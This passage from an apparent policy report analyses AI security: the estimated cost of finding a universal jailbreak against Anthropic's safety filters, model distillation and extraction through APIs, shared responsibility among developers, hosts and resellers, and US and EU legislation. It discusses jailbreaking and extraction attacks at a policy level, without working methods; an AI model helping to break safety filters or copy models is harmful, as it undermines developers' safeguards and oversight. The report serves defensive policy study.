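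For filters, the nearest equivalent is the time testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's testers found none in an estimated 1,736 hours with its final design. If finds occur at random, the true average could still be as short as about 580 hours, at the 95% confidence level. At that average and $100 an hour, a universal jailbreak would cost about $58,000 to find, which a criminal group could afford.

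The result also depends on who does the testing, since outside experts broke an earlier version that Anthropic's paid testers had not broken. A safe's rating applies to each safe separately because a burglar has to start again with the next one, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and others can use it with almost no effort until the developer changes the filter. Anthropic's proposed severity scale measures how much a failure matters, but measuring how hard the failure is to cause still requires a separate test.

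Copying is no easier to score. Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning tokens doesn't show how much a student model can still learn from summaries. A more useful score would be the cost to a copier of reaching a given level of ability:

copier's cost = accounts and API fees + computing for training + staff.

To estimate it, someone would have to train student models much as a well-funded copier would. Universities can rarely afford that.

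The lack of scores also weakens the incentive to invest in security. A developer that spends more on it has no score to show customers what they are getting, and a careless competitor can describe its product in the same words.

### What outsiders cannot see or test

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out whether academic research on attacks matched real systems. All six kinds of attack they examined were relevant in practice, but research was often "too generous with the attacker". Many papers on model stealing, for example, assumed the attacker could send far more requests than the surveyed companies would usually allow.

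The 2023 survey's results on the number of requests attackers can make are now a poor guide to public APIs. The survey left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it mostly describes companies that run their own models. Within three years, one company's network of accounts had conducted 151 million exchanges with Claude. A researcher who had lowered the assumed number of requests to match the survey would have greatly underestimated the threat to a commercial chatbot. Without data from working systems, researchers can easily overestimate or underestimate attackers.

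Grosse and colleagues also found that practitioners' knowledge of AI security did not influence how much access outsiders had to their systems. This is some evidence that publishing more research will not by itself change what companies do.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, because a copier who knows exactly which pattern triggers a ban can avoid it. But secrecy also makes companies' claims hard to check. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that the debate over distillation has rested on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. It adds that the public record does not show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on copying.

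Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps, but they may take a legal risk by trying. To test a defence against distillation, a researcher has to collect a model's answers and train another model on them, as copiers do, but on a small scale. Many providers' terms restrict this. A bill introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would have increased the legal risk. Its original text defines a "model extraction attack" broadly enough to include unauthorised training that breaks such terms, even if the researcher uses a real name and a single account.

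Under the original text, any foreign person who conducts such an attack also counts as an "entity of concern", whatever their country. A European university group testing a defence could therefore meet the definition unless the provider had given permission. The US government would probably not impose sanctions on the group, but the university's lawyers might still advise against the project.

Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it. Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, because terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. Maldonado also wants explicit legal protection (a safe harbour) for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing.

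A safe harbour needs clear limits to be useful. Cathedral and Anthropic ended up in a dispute even though Anthropic had invited such tests. Legal protection would let researchers test the public product with less fear, but it wouldn't give them access to a provider's account records or internal filters.

### When four parties share the controls

A model in commercial use often passes through several companies, and each controls a different part of the system.

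| Party | What it controls | What it may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, the model's training, many of the filters | Who uses a product that another business has built on the model |
| Cloud host | Machines and accounts on its own platform | Requests that the same person sends through other platforms |
| Reseller or aggregator | Sign-up and records of end users | Warning signs the developer has found elsewhere |
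| Customer | API keys, staff and agents' permissions | Weaknesses in the model or the host's systems |

Sometimes a failure by any one party is enough to cause harm. If four parties each have an independent 5% chance of a serious lapse in a year, the chance that all four avoid one is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That chance rises to only about 84% if one party halves its risk, but to about 90% if all four do. Each party therefore gets only a small benefit from its own spending unless the others act too.

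The theft of credentials from Microsoft's customers is an example, because the customers' lapse was enough to expose a service that Microsoft ran and models that OpenAI built.

In other cases, divided control can add protection, because any one party may be able to stop the harm. For example, someone trying to copy a model has to avoid detection by both the cloud host and the developer. This works much better if the two share what they have seen. But Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that companies still shared only limited information about distillation, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to exchange with competitors.

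The article argues that narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers would want to review each one, which is too slow when copiers replace banned accounts within hours. US regulators issued a statement in 2014 to settle a similar doubt about sharing information on cyberattacks, and Congress put the protection into law the following year. The author's organisation has asked regulators for a new statement covering AI. Given this precedent, the obstacle looks unusually easy to remove.

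### How far would $10 million go?

The $10 million in the 2025 survey's question would pay for about 17 security engineers for two years if each cost $300,000 a year. Anthropic's engineering effort in 2026 probably cost more than $10 million within a few months. The survey's sum is too small for work such as redesigning chips, constructing secure buildings or moving every internal service to new controls.

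Replacing insecure technology after it has spread can cost far more. The House committees note that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks. That is 500 times the survey's figure, but the programme paid for physical equipment, and software may be cheaper to replace.

However, $10 million is a lot for research funding. In February 2025 the US funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, an average of $1.9 million per area. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund. Both programmes mainly concern how models behave and how to oversee them, and neither was set up to improve weight protection or account management.

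Some useful work on interfaces has also been cheap, such as the experiments by Carlini and colleagues that led two companies to change their APIs. The survey's sum could pay for more than 600 prizes of $15,000, the most that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak, or for university researchers to test copying with larger student models. A lack of money therefore explains slow progress on weights much better than slow progress on filters, agents' permissions or measurement.

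### What governments have set in motion

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to dates for carrying out the White House accord on AI, which they signed in September 2026. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

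Outside auditors could reduce the problem of secrecy, because they may see records that a company would never publish. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The listed commitments don't mention weights, APIs or agents' permissions, so much depends on the standards each company writes for itself. If the six companies choose different standards, their audits won't produce comparable scores. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other developers' models, are not among the six, so the accord leaves out some of the companies that share responsibility for those models.

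The quality of the auditors is another open question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have a federal centre certify auditors and require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a certified auditor. The audits would check whether companies comply with the bill's transparency requirements, which is easier than measuring how well their systems resist attack.

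The European Union has more detailed rules on weights. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers companies a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. This standard is close to RAND's SL3. For unreleased weights, companies must keep a register of every place that stores a copy and give access only to the people and software that need it. They must also review the interfaces to the weights, harden them with measures such as output limits, and limit how many people can bypass them.

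The code addresses secrecy in two ways. Companies must report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within days, although the public may never see the reports. They must also give some independent evaluators access to their models, and may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour that Maldonado wants from Congress. The code covers copying through an API in much less detail, and it provides no common security score.

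US bills on distillation mostly try to deter the copiers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the Model Theft Act and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but the full House has not passed it. The version introduced in April would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities have copied American models or supplied false accounts for copying them. It would also have officials examine the strengths and weaknesses of different detection methods. IAPS explains that a committee would then vote on adding those entities to an export blacklist, and that the president could impose sanctions. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and a voluntary channel for companies to share information with the government.

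These provisions would make more evidence public and reach foreign resellers, which no developer can control alone. They would also create work for American intermediaries. Just Security expects blacklisting to require cloud hosts and API intermediaries to screen their customers. It expects full sanctions to raise hard questions for businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

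Two other proposals could each eventually lead to tests of different companies' systems under the same conditions. The AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. An amendment to another bill, published by the House Science Committee (2026), is broader and would have a federal body evaluate and improve defences against model extraction, jailbreaks, prompt injection and other threats.

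Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a Senate bill, would address the antitrust problem by giving developers a legal defence if they were sued for cooperating in good faith against theft, distillation and other serious security risks. The defence would also cover agreements to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model, if the companies gave written notice first. That could ease the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor, because rivals could agree to hold back together. But it would also let dominant companies coordinate their releases, so the definition of a security risk would matter a great deal.

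The distillation bills do little to change developers' incentives to prevent misuse. Sanctions on those who copy a model protect the developer's investment, which the developer already had a reason to protect. They don't change what a developer loses when someone uses its model to hack a hospital.
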